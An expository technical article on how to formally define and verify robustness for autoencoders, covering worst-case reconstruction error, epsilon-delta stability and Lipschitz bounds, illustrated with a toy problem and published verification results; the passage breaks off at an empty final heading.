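# Formal definitions of robustness for autoencoders: reconstruction stability, denoising and generalisation

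## Autoencoders and what a verifiable property looks like

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output through an internal summary, called the code. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data, clean up noisy images and sensor readings, and detect anomalies, since a network that has learnt to copy normal data tends to copy unusual data badly. All these uses depend on how the network behaves on inputs outside its training data, including slightly altered versions of the training data. Engineers call an autoencoder robust when that behaviour is acceptable, but the word covers several requirements, and a network can meet one and fail another. To prove that a network meets a requirement, one must first write the requirement as a mathematical statement about a function.

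### The network and its training

The encoder E takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as pixel values, and produces the code z = E(x), a list of k numbers. The decoder D turns the code back into a list of n numbers. The autoencoder is the whole map f(x) = D(E(x)), and the distance between x and f(x) is its reconstruction error at x. (In a variational autoencoder the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, which makes the reconstruction random.)

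Usually k is much smaller than n, which makes the code a bottleneck. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, describe the bottleneck's effect through the Jacobian, the matrix of the map's partial derivatives. A code of k numbers limits the rank of that matrix to k, so a small change in the input can move the output in at most k independent directions. If an image has 784 pixels and the code has two numbers, all possible outputs lie on a surface of at most two dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space, and the network cannot reproduce an image off that surface. This limitation is partly intended. Böing (2023), in *Verification of Unsupervised Neural Networks*, notes that small reconstruction errors are desirable because a network that copied everything perfectly would also copy the noise.

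Training adjusts the weights of E and D to make the squared reconstruction error small, summed over the training inputs x₁, …, x_N:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(xᵢ)‖₂²

Denoising training, a common variant, feeds in corrupted inputs and compares the outputs with the clean originals. In either case, the sum runs over finitely many examples and does not directly constrain f anywhere else, which causes most of the difficulty in defining robustness. Fumero and colleagues argue that models can reach similarly low loss and still interpolate differently away from the training data.

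### Two distances

The double bars above denote the L2 (Euclidean) distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. One disturbance can be larger than another in L2 but smaller in L∞. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, because √784 is 28. Changing one pixel by 0.9 gives 0.9 under both. In n dimensions the L2 distance is at least the L∞ distance and at most √n times as large, so a bound in one implies a bound in the other, though often a weak one.

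Training generally uses L2, which gives smooth gradients, while proofs often use L∞. Böing, for example, trains with the squared L2 loss and analyses the result in L∞. L∞ is practical for proofs because "within ε of x* in L∞" means that every coordinate xᵢ lies between x*ᵢ − ε and x*ᵢ + ε. These linear inequalities describe a box. The L2 ball has a curved boundary, so solvers built for linear constraints do not accept it directly. Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for a language in which users write properties of networks, encodes the L∞ box with a separate bound on each pixel.

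### ReLU networks as piecewise affine functions

Much of the work on exact verification concerns networks whose only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every other step is affine, meaning it multiplies by constants and adds constants. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a network with one input that computes max(0, 2x + 1). Its output is 0 for x below −0.5 and 2x + 1 from there on, so it has two affine pieces that meet at a kink. A function is piecewise affine if its input space can be divided into regions, each with its own affine formula.

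Larger ReLU networks have the same structure with more pieces. For any input, some ReLUs are active (they receive a positive number) and the rest are inactive. Active units pass their number through unchanged and inactive ones return zero, so the network is affine as long as this pattern stays the same. Böing computes the affine formula that holds around an input by setting the weights and bias feeding each inactive unit to zero, then multiplying the layers together. The inputs that share a pattern satisfy a fixed list of linear inequalities, so they fill a region with flat sides.

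Böing's smallest example is an autoencoder that encodes each point (a, b) in the plane as the single number max(0, a − b). The line a = b divides the plane into two regions. Where a ≤ b, the code is zero and every input gives the same output. Where a > b, the code is a − b and the output is an affine function of the code.

This structure makes proof possible, since a claim about the whole network holds if it holds on every piece, and checking it on one piece is a problem in linear algebra. But proof takes a lot of computation, because a network with m ReLUs has up to 2^m activation patterns, or about 10³⁰ for 100 ReLUs, although many never occur.

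Considering only ReLU networks loses little generality, because they can approximate any integrable function and make the error integrated over the whole space arbitrarily small. However, the error can still be large on a small region.

### The form of a verifiable property

A verifiable property of a network f has the form

for every x in a region A, a stated condition on f(x) holds.

Albarghouthi calls membership of the region the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition. An input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the property. For example, he takes the function that adds 1 and the claim that every x ≤ 0.1 gives an output of at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the claim is false. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives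 the general form as ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)). For an autoencoder, the postcondition Q often has to refer to x as well as f(x), because copying relates the output to the input.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a block of radio symbols, the radio channel disturbs the symbols, and the decoder rebuilds the image. The property is that for every block of received symbols in a box around the transmitted block, the mean absolute pixel error is at most τ. The region A is a set of codes rather than images, but the property has the same form. The paper uses absolute error instead of the customary squared error because |r| = ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r), which lets the verifier treat the error measure as one more ReLU layer.

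Choosing the region A is a modelling decision. Ideally A would contain exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most applications nobody has a precise mathematical description of that set. The usual substitute is a union of small regions, one around each training point. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) splits the specification further, into the set of admissible inputs, a limit on their distance from a reference input, and the behaviour that counts as failure. People who agree that a network should be robust may still disagree on any of these.

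A property of this form covers every point in a region, including those that no test has tried. The standard test score for an autoencoder is its average squared error over a test set, which can hide a failure on a single test point. A map that copies 999 test points exactly and misses the last by 1 has an average squared error of 0.001 and a largest error of 1. Taking the maximum over the test set would reveal that failure, but it would not rule out larger errors at the infinitely many untested points in the region. In radio tests, Le and colleagues observed a worst error of 0.082, against a proved bound of 0.128. Further transmissions could have raised the worst observed error, but no number of them could have proved the bound.

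*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading sampling can be. One property it studies in image classifiers is that outputs stay close together across a small ball around each image. The property held at 100 per cent of the points drawn at random from the balls, but a verifier confirmed it for only 0.5 per cent of the test images on a conventionally trained network for pictures of clothing. Violations can occupy so small a share of a high-dimensional ball that random draws miss them.

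The same experiment shows that a network can be trained for a property without having it. Casadio and colleagues trained some networks towards a strict requirement, that the output never move by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. No test image satisfied that requirement under the verifier. The training still helped a great deal, as the networks satisfied the weaker requirement, that outputs stay close, at 100 per cent of the clothing images and 97 per cent of a set of traffic signs. A proof applies only to one function with fixed weights, so anyone who retrains the network has to prove the property again.

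### Why the classifier definition does not carry over

Most research on robustness concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a few classes. A classifier is robust around a reference image if it gives the correct class the highest score for every input x within ε of that image. Böing starts from the observation that autoencoders have no labels, so this definition does not apply to them.

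A robustness definition for autoencoders needs an explicit tolerance for changes in the output. A classifier needs no such tolerance because it maps a continuum of inputs to a handful of labels, so its label can stay constant over a whole ball even if its scores change, as long as the same class scores highest. Requiring an autoencoder's output to stay constant would be far too strict, because the autoencoder would then give the same reconstruction for every signal in the ball and copy at most one of them correctly.

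The property also needs something to compare the output with. Comparing it with the input gives a condition on the reconstruction error. Böing uses this comparison, arguing that every autoencoder is meant to reconstruct its input, whatever its eventual use. Comparing the output with the output at a nearby reference input gives a condition on stability. A third option is to compare the output with the clean signal that was disturbed to produce the input.

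Casadio and colleagues argue that a classifier's output on a perturbed input should be compared with its output on the unperturbed input, because comparing it with the true answer mixes accuracy into the measurement of robustness. The argument is less decisive for autoencoders, since the true answer may be exactly what the user wants in denoising.

The classifier definition of robustness does apply in one case, when an anomaly detector labels inputs normal or anomalous by comparing an autoencoder's reconstruction error with a threshold. The definition covers the combined system, but does not specify what the autoencoder itself should do.

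### A toy problem with four maps

A small example in the plane shows that these requirements differ. The clean set, the signals that the autoencoder should reproduce, is the line segment of points (t, 0) with t from −1 to 1. The training points are the five with t = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. All distances are L∞, so the distance from (a, b) to (t, 0) is the larger of |a − t| and |b|. Roughly, the first coordinate is signal and the second is disturbance, although a disturbance may also change the first.

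| Map | Output for input (a, b) | Output for (0.3, 0.2) | Smallest sufficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (a, b) | (0.3, 0.2) | two numbers |
| Constant | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | none |
| Projection | (a, 0) | (0.3, 0) | one number |
| Memoriser | the nearest training point | (0.5, 0) | one of five symbols |

All four have counterparts among real networks. *Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to reproduce a single image of a handwritten 7. Convolutional networks of up to five layers learned approximately the identity, while a 20-layer network output the 7 for every input. A one-layer linear autoencoder trained by gradient descent from zero weights learns the projection. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) explains that this training finds the smallest weight matrix that fits the data, which is the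 projection onto the span of the training points. Here the span is the horizontal axis. The data determine what the matrix does to the first coordinate but not the second, and the smallest matrix sends the second to zero.

The same researchers also trained autoencoders that memorised their training data. A 14-layer autoencoder trained on 20 handwritten digits mapped arbitrary images to one of the 20 in a single pass. Other networks needed several passes, with each output fed back in as input. A follow-up paper, *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2019), showed that this iteration recovers training samples. Autoencoders with narrow codes can also memorise. Among 30 convolutional autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers, Fumero and colleagues found that those with the smallest codes, from 2 to 16 numbers, tended to do so.

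The toy memoriser needs a rule for ties, because several training points can be equally near in L∞ to a point off the line. For example, (0.1, 0.6) is at distance 0.6 from three of them. The memoriser picks the tied training point whose first coordinate is nearest to a, and if two still tie, it picks the one on the left. So it rounds a to the nearest multiple of 0.5 between −1 and 1 and sets b to zero.

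Unlike the other three maps, the memoriser jumps. The inputs (0.24, 0) and (0.26, 0) are 0.02 apart, and their outputs, (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), are 0.5 apart. The same happens at a = −0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. A ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump, but it can climb steeply. Choose a small width w, and let c run over the four jump positions:

g(a) = −1 + Σ_c (1/2w) · [max(0, a − c + w/2) − max(0, a − c − w/2)]

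The network that returns (g(a), 0) needs eight ReLUs. It agrees with the memoriser everywhere except in four strips of width w, where its output rises from one training point to the next with slope 1/(2w), which is 50 for w = 0.01. Shrinking w makes the strips and the average difference from the memoriser arbitrarily small, but the two maps still differ by 0.25 at the centre of each strip.

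## Worst-case reconstruction error over a region

The most direct requirement on an autoencoder is that it copy every input in a stated region to within some tolerance. Böing, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, turned this requirement into two definitions. An unsupervised adversarial example at threshold τ is an input x with

‖x − f(x)‖ > τ

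and the worst-case reconstruction error of f over a region A is

wce(f, A) = sup { ‖x − f(x)‖ : x in A }

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no error in A exceeds, so A contains no adversarial example at τ exactly when wce(f, A) ≤ τ. The definitions work with any distance, and the paper's experiments use L∞.

In research on classifiers, an adversarial example usually lies very close to an input that the network labels correctly. Böing and colleagues do not require this closeness. They call an input adversarial when the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, even if it reconstructs every neighbouring input just as badly.

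For the toy problem, let A be the rectangle [−1, 1] × [−h, h], which contains the clean segment and every point reached by disturbing a clean point by up to h in the second coordinate.

| Map | Error at an input | wce, h = 0.1 | wce, h = 0.5 | wce, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | distance to (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Projection | distance to the horizontal axis | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
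| Memoriser | distance to the nearest training point | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The identity, the projection and the memoriser all copy the five training points exactly, so they have the same training loss. On the thin rectangle, the memoriser has the largest worst-case error of the three because it is off by 0.25 midway between training points. On the taller rectangles, the projection and the memoriser have the same worst-case error, since the largest errors come from the second coordinate, which both maps set to zero. At h = 1, even the constant map has the same worst-case error as these two.

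### Choosing the region

A has to be bounded because the reconstruction error usually has no upper limit over the whole input space. This can be proved for any autoencoder whose code has fewer numbers than the input and whose encoder is continuous, as every ReLU encoder is. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, if a cube of half-width r is centred on any point, at least one pair of opposite points on its surface has the same code, and therefore the same output. The two points are 2r apart in L∞, so the output is at least r away from one of them. The worst-case error over the cube is therefore at least r, however well the autoencoder was trained, and it grows without limit as the cube grows.

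By the same argument, if a bounded region A contains a cube of half-width r, every continuous autoencoder with a bottleneck has a worst-case error of at least r on A. The thin toy rectangle contains a square of half-width 0.1, so the projection's worst-case error of 0.1 is the lowest possible for a continuous map with a one-number code. The identity achieves a lower error only because its code has two numbers.

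Böing and colleagues leave the choice of A to the user because, they say, it depends on the application and the training data. Their method accepts any finite union of bounded regions with flat sides. The result is easy to misread if A omits inputs that the network will receive in use, or if A is so large that the worst case may be an input that never occurs.

A system's physics can sometimes determine the region. In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and a decoder as parts of a system that estimates an oscillator's full state from measurements of one variable. One of their two test cases, the reverse Duffing oscillator, conserves energy, so a trajectory that starts in a given set stays within a certain energy range. They enclosed the states in that range in a box and proved that the reconstruction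 error over the box is at most 0.0598. The other test case, the Van der Pol oscillator, settles into a closed loop. They covered a band around the loop with small boxes and proved a bound of 0.023 over the band. They left out states far from the loop, partly because their method of generating training data became unstable there.

These bounds can be used to guarantee the accuracy of state estimates. For the Duffing oscillator, the long-run error of the estimate is guaranteed to be at most 0.181, and the worst-case reconstruction error accounts for 0.0598 of that limit. The state has two dimensions and the code has five, so there is no bottleneck and the floor does not apply.

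### Proved errors against sampled errors

The 2020 experiments used small autoencoders with 35 inputs, a code of five ReLU units and 35 outputs. One dataset contained artificial sine waves with cycles of 35 and 105 time steps and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Cutting the waves into 35-step windows gives four kinds of window: a full short cycle, and the beginning, middle and end of a long one. For each kind, A was a box around the clean curve, 0.2 wide in every dimension. The other dataset, ECG5000, contains heartbeat recordings. Böing and colleagues took the two main classes, cut each into four windows, and let A be the class's average curve with a margin of 0.25.

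To find the worst-case error, they used a solver to check whether any input in A has an error above τ, and narrowed τ to within 0.025 by bisection. For comparison, they sampled random points from A and kept the largest error.

| Sine window | Proved worst-case error | Largest sampled error |
|---|---|---|
| Full short cycle | 0.297 | 0.211 |
| Beginning of long cycle | 0.422 | 0.255 |
| Middle of long cycle | 0.297 | 0.214 |
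| End of long cycle | 0.266 | 0.189 |

On the sine windows, the sampled estimates were 28 to 40 per cent below the proved values. On the eight heartbeat windows, the proved values ranged from 0.766 to 1.453, and the sampled estimates were 13 to 29 per cent lower. All these gaps are larger than the search's accuracy of 0.025. Böing reports that the sampled estimates for the sine windows did not rise as sampling continued.

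Böing found most of the worst inputs at corners of the box, which explains the shortfall. On any one affine piece of a ReLU network, the error in a single coordinate is the absolute value of an affine function, which reaches its maximum at a corner of the piece. A box in 35 dimensions has 2³⁵ corners, about 34 billion, and a random point almost never has all 35 coordinates near their limits.

The previous argument gives a floor of 0.1 for a box 0.2 wide and 0.25 for a margin of 0.25. The proved errors are 2.7 to 5.8 times these floors, so the bottleneck alone does not account for them. Even so, no amount of training could have brought them below the floors.

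A bound on the worst-case error can also show that an autoencoder keeps two groups of inputs apart. If the distance between two regions is greater than the sum of their worst-case errors, no point of one region can have the same output as a point of the other. Their codes must also differ, because the decoder turns equal codes into equal outputs. For the heartbeats, Böing, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders*, computed the range of possible outputs for each class at each time step. The ranges of the two classes overlap in the first three windows but are separate in the last, for example at time step 137.

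One such time step is enough to prove that the two classes never share a code in that window, so a later classifier could in principle tell them apart from the code alone. The overlap in the other windows doesn't settle whether the classes share a code there, because two sets of curves can have overlapping ranges at every time step without having a curve in common.

### Lower bounds and maps of the error

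The same kind of proof can bound the error from below. The solver searches for an input whose error is below τ in every coordinate, rather than one with a large error in some coordinate. If no such input exists, every point in the region has an error of at least τ in at least one coordinate.

Böing describes how to combine the two bounds into a map of the error over the input space, which he calls an error landscape. The procedure starts with one region, computes its largest and smallest error, and cuts it in two. It then repeats this on the piece with the widest gap between the two errors, until the error is nearly constant on each piece. Cuts parallel to the axes give pieces that are easy to describe, while cuts between the inputs with the smallest and largest error are meant to require fewer pieces. Each piece needs its own proofs, so a precise map of a high-dimensional space may require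 a great many proofs.

In the toy problem, the maps are simple enough to draw by hand. The projection's error depends only on the second coordinate, so its map consists of horizontal bands. The memoriser's map consists of nested squares around the training points.

### Anomaly detection

Among applications, anomaly detection depends most directly on such a map. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold τ, so an upper bound of τ on the error over a region proves that it never raises an alarm there, and a lower bound above τ proves that it always does.

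*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) illustrates the method by giving a picture of a shoe to a network trained on handwritten digits. It adds that the method would fail if the network had learned the identity function, because it would then copy the shoe as accurately as the digits.

A network can fail in the same way without being the identity. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that some autoencoders have zero error at points arbitrarily far from all training data. Their proof starts with principal component analysis, which projects data onto the flat subspace that fits it best. Points already in that subspace are unchanged by the projection, so they have zero error however far they are from the data. A linear autoencoder at its training optimum computes the same projection and therefore has the same zero-error points. For ReLU networks,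 they give an example with data on a diagonal line, where the simplest network that copies the data also copies the rest of the line beyond them. In experiments on artificial data and real images, nonlinear autoencoders reconstructed anomalies well both beyond the data and in the gaps between clusters.

Böing expects the region that a detector accepts as normal to be bounded in most cases, because the training data are. The linear proof shows that the region can be unbounded, and the toy projection is an example because it copies (100, 0) perfectly. With τ = 0.25, the memoriser raises an alarm exactly when the input lies outside the rectangle [−1.25, 1.25] × [−0.25, 0.25]. It is the better detector, even though it copies clean signals less accurately than the projection. Böing also warns that a map of the error describes the autoencoder and not the data, so a region in which the detector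 provably raises no alarm may still contain real anomalies.

### Attacks on detectors that use reconstruction error

Several papers from 2026 show how easily an attacker can move the error across a threshold. Two of them concern detectors that treat a low error as a sign that an image is AI-generated, the reverse of the usual rule. Many image generators produce a code and then decode it with an autoencoder, which tends to reconstruct the generator's images more accurately than it does photographs.

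Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, slightly altered generated images to raise their reconstruction error. They tested three detectors on 300 generated images and 100 photographs. Performance generally fell to chance or below once the attack could change each pixel value by three or four of the 256 brightness levels (3/255 or 4/255). Alterations computed against one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another.

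In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) reduced the accuracy of three detectors to nearly zero with changes of up to 8/255. One detector measures the error of an autoencoder, while the other two rely on the diffusion model that generates the images. When the attacker knew neither the detector's method nor its training data, accuracy still fell to about 50 per cent, because the detectors put nearly every image in the same class. Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to the errors being so small that a slight alteration outweighs them. For one detector, the attack changed the pattern of errors by about 90 per cent of its original size.

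Training on attacked images left that detector's accuracy under attack between 0 and 3.4 per cent. It helped another detector unevenly, with accuracy ranging from 23 to 90 per cent depending on the image generator. This training adjusted the classifier applied to the reconstruction errors. Böing reports better results from training the autoencoder itself on inputs that it reconstructs badly. This substantially reduced the worst-case error on every dataset tried, but the networks were far smaller than an image generator's.

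An attacker can also lower the error, which is necessary to evade an ordinary anomaly detector. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) studies a detector for malicious network traffic whose threshold is the 95th percentile of the errors on harmless training traffic. The attack changes only the timing of the data packets, so the traffic keeps its harmful effect while the error drops below the threshold. To detect this, Bunzel and Siwakoti measured how much of the error falls on the timing data. This check caught 99.7 per cent of the altered samples with two false alarms in 39,058, but it caught only 28 and 24 per cent for two kinds of attack on one smart light bulb. They also assumed that the attacker does not know about the check.

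The bounds defined above would rule these attacks out if anyone could prove them for networks of this size. An image detector needs an upper bound on the error over all small alterations of a generated image, while a traffic detector needs a lower bound over all the timing changes an attacker can make. The solver used in 2020 failed even on networks for standard small-image datasets.

### Perfect copying and noise removal

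The worst-case error is a flawed measure of quality because the identity map has zero error on every region, even though it compresses nothing, removes no noise and detects no anomalies.

A map that removes noise necessarily scores worse. Suppose that x is a clean signal c plus a disturbance of size s, and that the map returns exactly c. Its reconstruction error at x is then s. At the toy input (0.3, 0.2), made from the clean signal (0.3, 0), the projection has a reconstruction error of 0.2 and a recovery error of 0, and for the identity the two numbers change places. The triangle inequality gives the general rule:

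‖x − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − c‖ ≥ s

The reconstruction error and the recovery error add up to at least s, so they cannot both be below s/2. Whether a large worst-case error is a fault therefore depends on whether A contains noise that the network should remove.

The regions in the 2020 experiments do contain such noise, which makes the proved values hard to interpret on their own. Böing and colleagues found that the outputs for the worst inputs were smooth in three of the four sine windows, a sign that the network was removing noise. In the fourth, the beginning of the long cycle, the output was rougher and the worst-case error was the highest, at 0.422. Noise removal probably accounts for some of the error in the other three windows, but the worst-case error alone does not show how much.

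One could restrict A to the clean set. The identity and the projection then both score 0, the memoriser 0.25 and the constant map 1. This removes the penalty for cleaning up noise, but it also removes every noisy input from the test.

The worst-case error also does not measure how abruptly the output changes. The ReLU version of the memoriser, with strips of width 0.01, has a worst-case error of 0.245 on the thin rectangle, slightly lower than the original's 0.25, even though its output climbs steeply in places.

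## Stability of the output around a reference input

To detect the abrupt changes that the worst-case error misses, one has to compare outputs with each other. Choose a reference input x*, such as a clean signal, and ask how far the output can move from f(x*) as the input moves away from x*. Böing calls an autoencoder ε-δ robust at x* if, for every input x,

‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ δ

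His version has strict inequalities, which matters only in borderline cases. The robustness radius at x* is the supremum of the values of ε for which the property holds with δ fixed.

Böing illustrates the definition with an autoencoder that encodes (a, b) as max(0, 2a − 0.5b) and outputs the code followed by a zero. At the reference input (0.5, 0), the output is (1, 0). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the property fails because the input (0.6, −0.1) gives (1.25, 0), which is 0.25 away from the reference output. Raising a by ε and lowering b by ε changes the code by 2.5ε, the most possible for a change of that size. The radius for δ = 0.2 is therefore 0.2/2.5 = 0.08.

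### Continuity and Lipschitz constants

The definition resembles that of continuity, except that it fixes the sizes of ε and δ. A map is continuous at x* if, for every δ above zero, some ε above zero works, however small. The ReLU version of the memoriser with strips of width 0.01 is continuous everywhere, but at (0.25, 0) its radius for δ = 0.1 is only 0.002. The original memoriser jumps at that point, so its radius there is zero for δ = 0.1. For δ = 0.5 its radius is 0.5, because that tolerance allows one jump in either direction. Continuity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for ε-δ robustness at the sizes that a user cares about.

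If f has Lipschitz constant L, two outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs, so the radius is at least δ/L at every reference input. Conversely, if the radius at any one point is r, then L is at least δ/r. In Böing's example, L is 2.5 and the radius is 0.08, which equals δ/L.

The radius δ/L is usually a pessimistic estimate, because the steepest place in the input space determines L. The ReLU memoriser has L = 50, which guarantees a radius of 0.002 for δ = 0.1. Its actual radius at (0, 0) is 0.247, since the output stays constant until the input comes close to a strip.

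*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the Lipschitz constant of a region as the supremum, over all pairs of points in it, of the change in output divided by the change in input. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) compares each point of a chosen set, in practice the training data, only with points within a distance r of it.

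Casadio and colleagues fix a single reference input and require that

‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ L‖x − x*‖ for every x within ε of x*.

The Lipschitz condition implies ε-δ robustness with δ = Lε. The converse is false, because the output change allowed by the Lipschitz condition shrinks to zero as x approaches x*, while ε-δ robustness allows a change of up to δ anywhere in the ball. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) applies the weaker ε-δ property to a control network, and notes that every counterexample to it also violates the Lipschitz condition, but not every violation of the Lipschitz condition is a counterexample to ε-δ robustness.

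Even the stronger condition barely constrains the map away from x*. The memoriser satisfies it at (0, 0) with L = 2 for every ε, although the map jumps and so has no Lipschitz constant. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, gives a similar example and points out that the map is Lipschitz if the condition holds at every reference input. Its Lipschitz constant is then at most L, whatever the value of ε. This follows from dividing the line between two distant points into steps shorter than ε and adding up the changes in output.

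For large networks, L is hard to compute. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes it as typically far too pessimistic. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case with two ReLU units in a row. The first computes y = max(0, 1000x), and the second computes max(0, −1000y). Because y is never negative, the final output is always zero, so L is 0, but the product of the constants is a million.

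### Links to worst-case error

Suppose that the reconstruction error is at most e at every point within ε of x*. To get from f(x) to f(x*), one can go from f(x) to x, from x to x*, and from x* to f(x*). These distances are at most e, ε and e, so

‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ 2e + ε

and the autoencoder is ε-δ robust at x* with δ = 2e + ε. The memoriser comes close to this limit. Its error near (0.25, 0) is at most 0.25, so a step of 0.01 could move the output by at most 0.51, and the step from (0.25, 0) to (0.26, 0) moves it by 0.5. Since 2e + ε is never smaller than ε, a bound on the worst-case error can show that a network does not magnify disturbances much, but it can never show that the network shrinks them.

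In the other direction, suppose that f is ε-δ robust at x* and that its error at x* itself is e*. Then for every x in the ball

‖x − f(x)‖ ≤ ε + δ + e*

The constant map reaches this limit at the reference input (1, 0), where δ = 0 and e* = 1, because its error at (1 + ε, 0) is 1 + ε.

When δ is smaller than ε, stability also sets a lower bound on the worst-case reconstruction error over the ball. Two opposite points on the ball's surface are 2ε apart, but their outputs are at most 2δ apart because both lie within δ of f(x*). The reconstruction errors at the two points must therefore add up to at least 2ε − 2δ, so at least one of them is ε − δ or more. Böing proved for one autoencoder that all inputs within 0.288 of a clean sine curve give outputs within 0.1 of it, so the network's reconstruction error is at least 0.188 somewhere in that ball.

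### Contraction and fidelity

That error does no harm if the points in the ball are noisy versions of x*. It does if they are clean signals in their own right. Suppose that f has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, so that it brings every pair of points closer together, and that it reconstructs two points at distance D with errors of at most e. Their outputs are at most LD apart, so D ≤ e + LD + e, which gives

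e ≥ (1 − L)D/2

The ends of the toy clean segment are 2 apart, so the error at one of them is at least 1 − L. The map that sends (a, b) to (La, 0) has exactly this error at both ends. Training cannot remove this minimum error, which grows with the spread of the data. When L is below 1, an autoencoder can reconstruct at most one input exactly.

Requiring ε-δ robustness with δ < ε at every clean signal leads to the same conflict. In the toy problem with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, eight steps of 0.25 lead from one end of the clean segment to the other, and each step changes the output by at most 0.1. The outputs at the two ends are therefore at most 0.8 apart, so the error is at least 0.6 at one end or the other. The conflict arises because the ball around a clean signal contains other clean signals, and their differences from it count as disturbances under this definition.

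For L = 1 the inequality gives no positive lower bound, and the identity and the projection both copy the clean segment exactly. Classifiers can need a larger constant. Lassance and colleagues point out that two training images of different classes can lie very close together, so a classifier that gets both right must change steeply between them. On the image datasets they examined, a constant below about 4 in L∞ would prevent zero training error. An autoencoder's targets are its inputs, so any two targets are as far apart as the corresponding inputs, and pairs of training points never require a constant above 1.

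An autoencoder f with a bottleneck may need an L2 Lipschitz constant above 1 to copy curved data exactly. Suppose that f never increases L2 distances and copies two points exactly. For any point on the line segment between them, the output can be no further from either end than the point itself is, and the only such output is the point itself. So f also copies the whole segment. If the clean set is a half-circle, f then has to copy the half-disc it encloses, which no continuous autoencoder with a one-number code can do. Copying the half-circle exactly through such a code therefore takes an L2 constant above 1.

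An autoencoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still reconstruct data more accurately than linear methods. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders that cannot increase distances, measured in a norm adjusted during training. Their reconstruction error was 12 to 24 per cent lower than that of principal component analysis, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L2 norm.

A network can also contract around each training point and still reproduce all of them, provided that it expands in between. The ReLU memoriser, for example, is flat around the training points and steep in strips between them.

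Classifiers with a strict limit on L show a comparable loss of performance. Lassance and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A network with such a limit misclassified 20.9 per cent of clean images, against 11.9 per cent for an ordinary network. On corrupted images it did slightly better, misclassifying 28.5 per cent against 31.6 per cent. The networks came from different papers and had different architectures, so the limit may not account for all of the difference.

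### A bound for autoencoders that reuse one map

*Sharp Reconstruction Bounds for Autoencoders Using the Same Forward Map* (Medina and Lam, 2026) studies how limits on stretching affect an unusual autoencoder that uses one map to both encode and decode. The network's state has observed coordinates, which start as the input, and hidden coordinates, which start at zero. The map acts on the whole state, the network resets the observed coordinates to zero, and the map acts again to rebuild the input from the hidden coordinates. A map that preserves distances can still fail to reconstruct the input. The identity map, for example, preserves every distance but leaves the hidden coordinates at zero, so the reset erases the input.

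Let the map stretch small displacements by factors of at least m and at most M. Medina and Lam measure how far the whole autoencoder is from a perfect copier by the largest value, over all inputs, of ‖Df(x) − I‖. Here Df(x) is the Jacobian of the autoencoder and I is the identity matrix, which is the Jacobian of a perfect copier. The smallest achievable value is

max{1 − M(M − m)/2, 0}

For a rotation, m = M = 1 and the value is 1. Exact copying of every input requires M(M − m) ≥ 2. If the map never shrinks a displacement (m = 1), M must therefore be at least 2, which allows the map to double some displacements.

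The result holds only when the numbers of observed and hidden coordinates are equal, odd and at least three. The map must also be smooth, have a smooth inverse and preserve orientation. Adding one hidden coordinate removes the obstacle. The bound also applies to all inputs taken together, not to each region separately. Medina and Lam construct maps that copy every point of a given ball exactly, with m and M as close to 1 as desired.

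Bounding the average error over a dataset needed further conditions on the map. This version was tested on the three spatial coordinates of 798,452 points from a laser scan of a forest. With three hidden coordinates and the data scaled down to 0.05, the average bound was 0.155 and the average training error was 0.185, both relative to the variance of the data. With four hidden coordinates, the error fell below 0.000006. The bound does not apply to ordinary autoencoders, because they have a separate encoder and decoder.

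### Scores of the four maps

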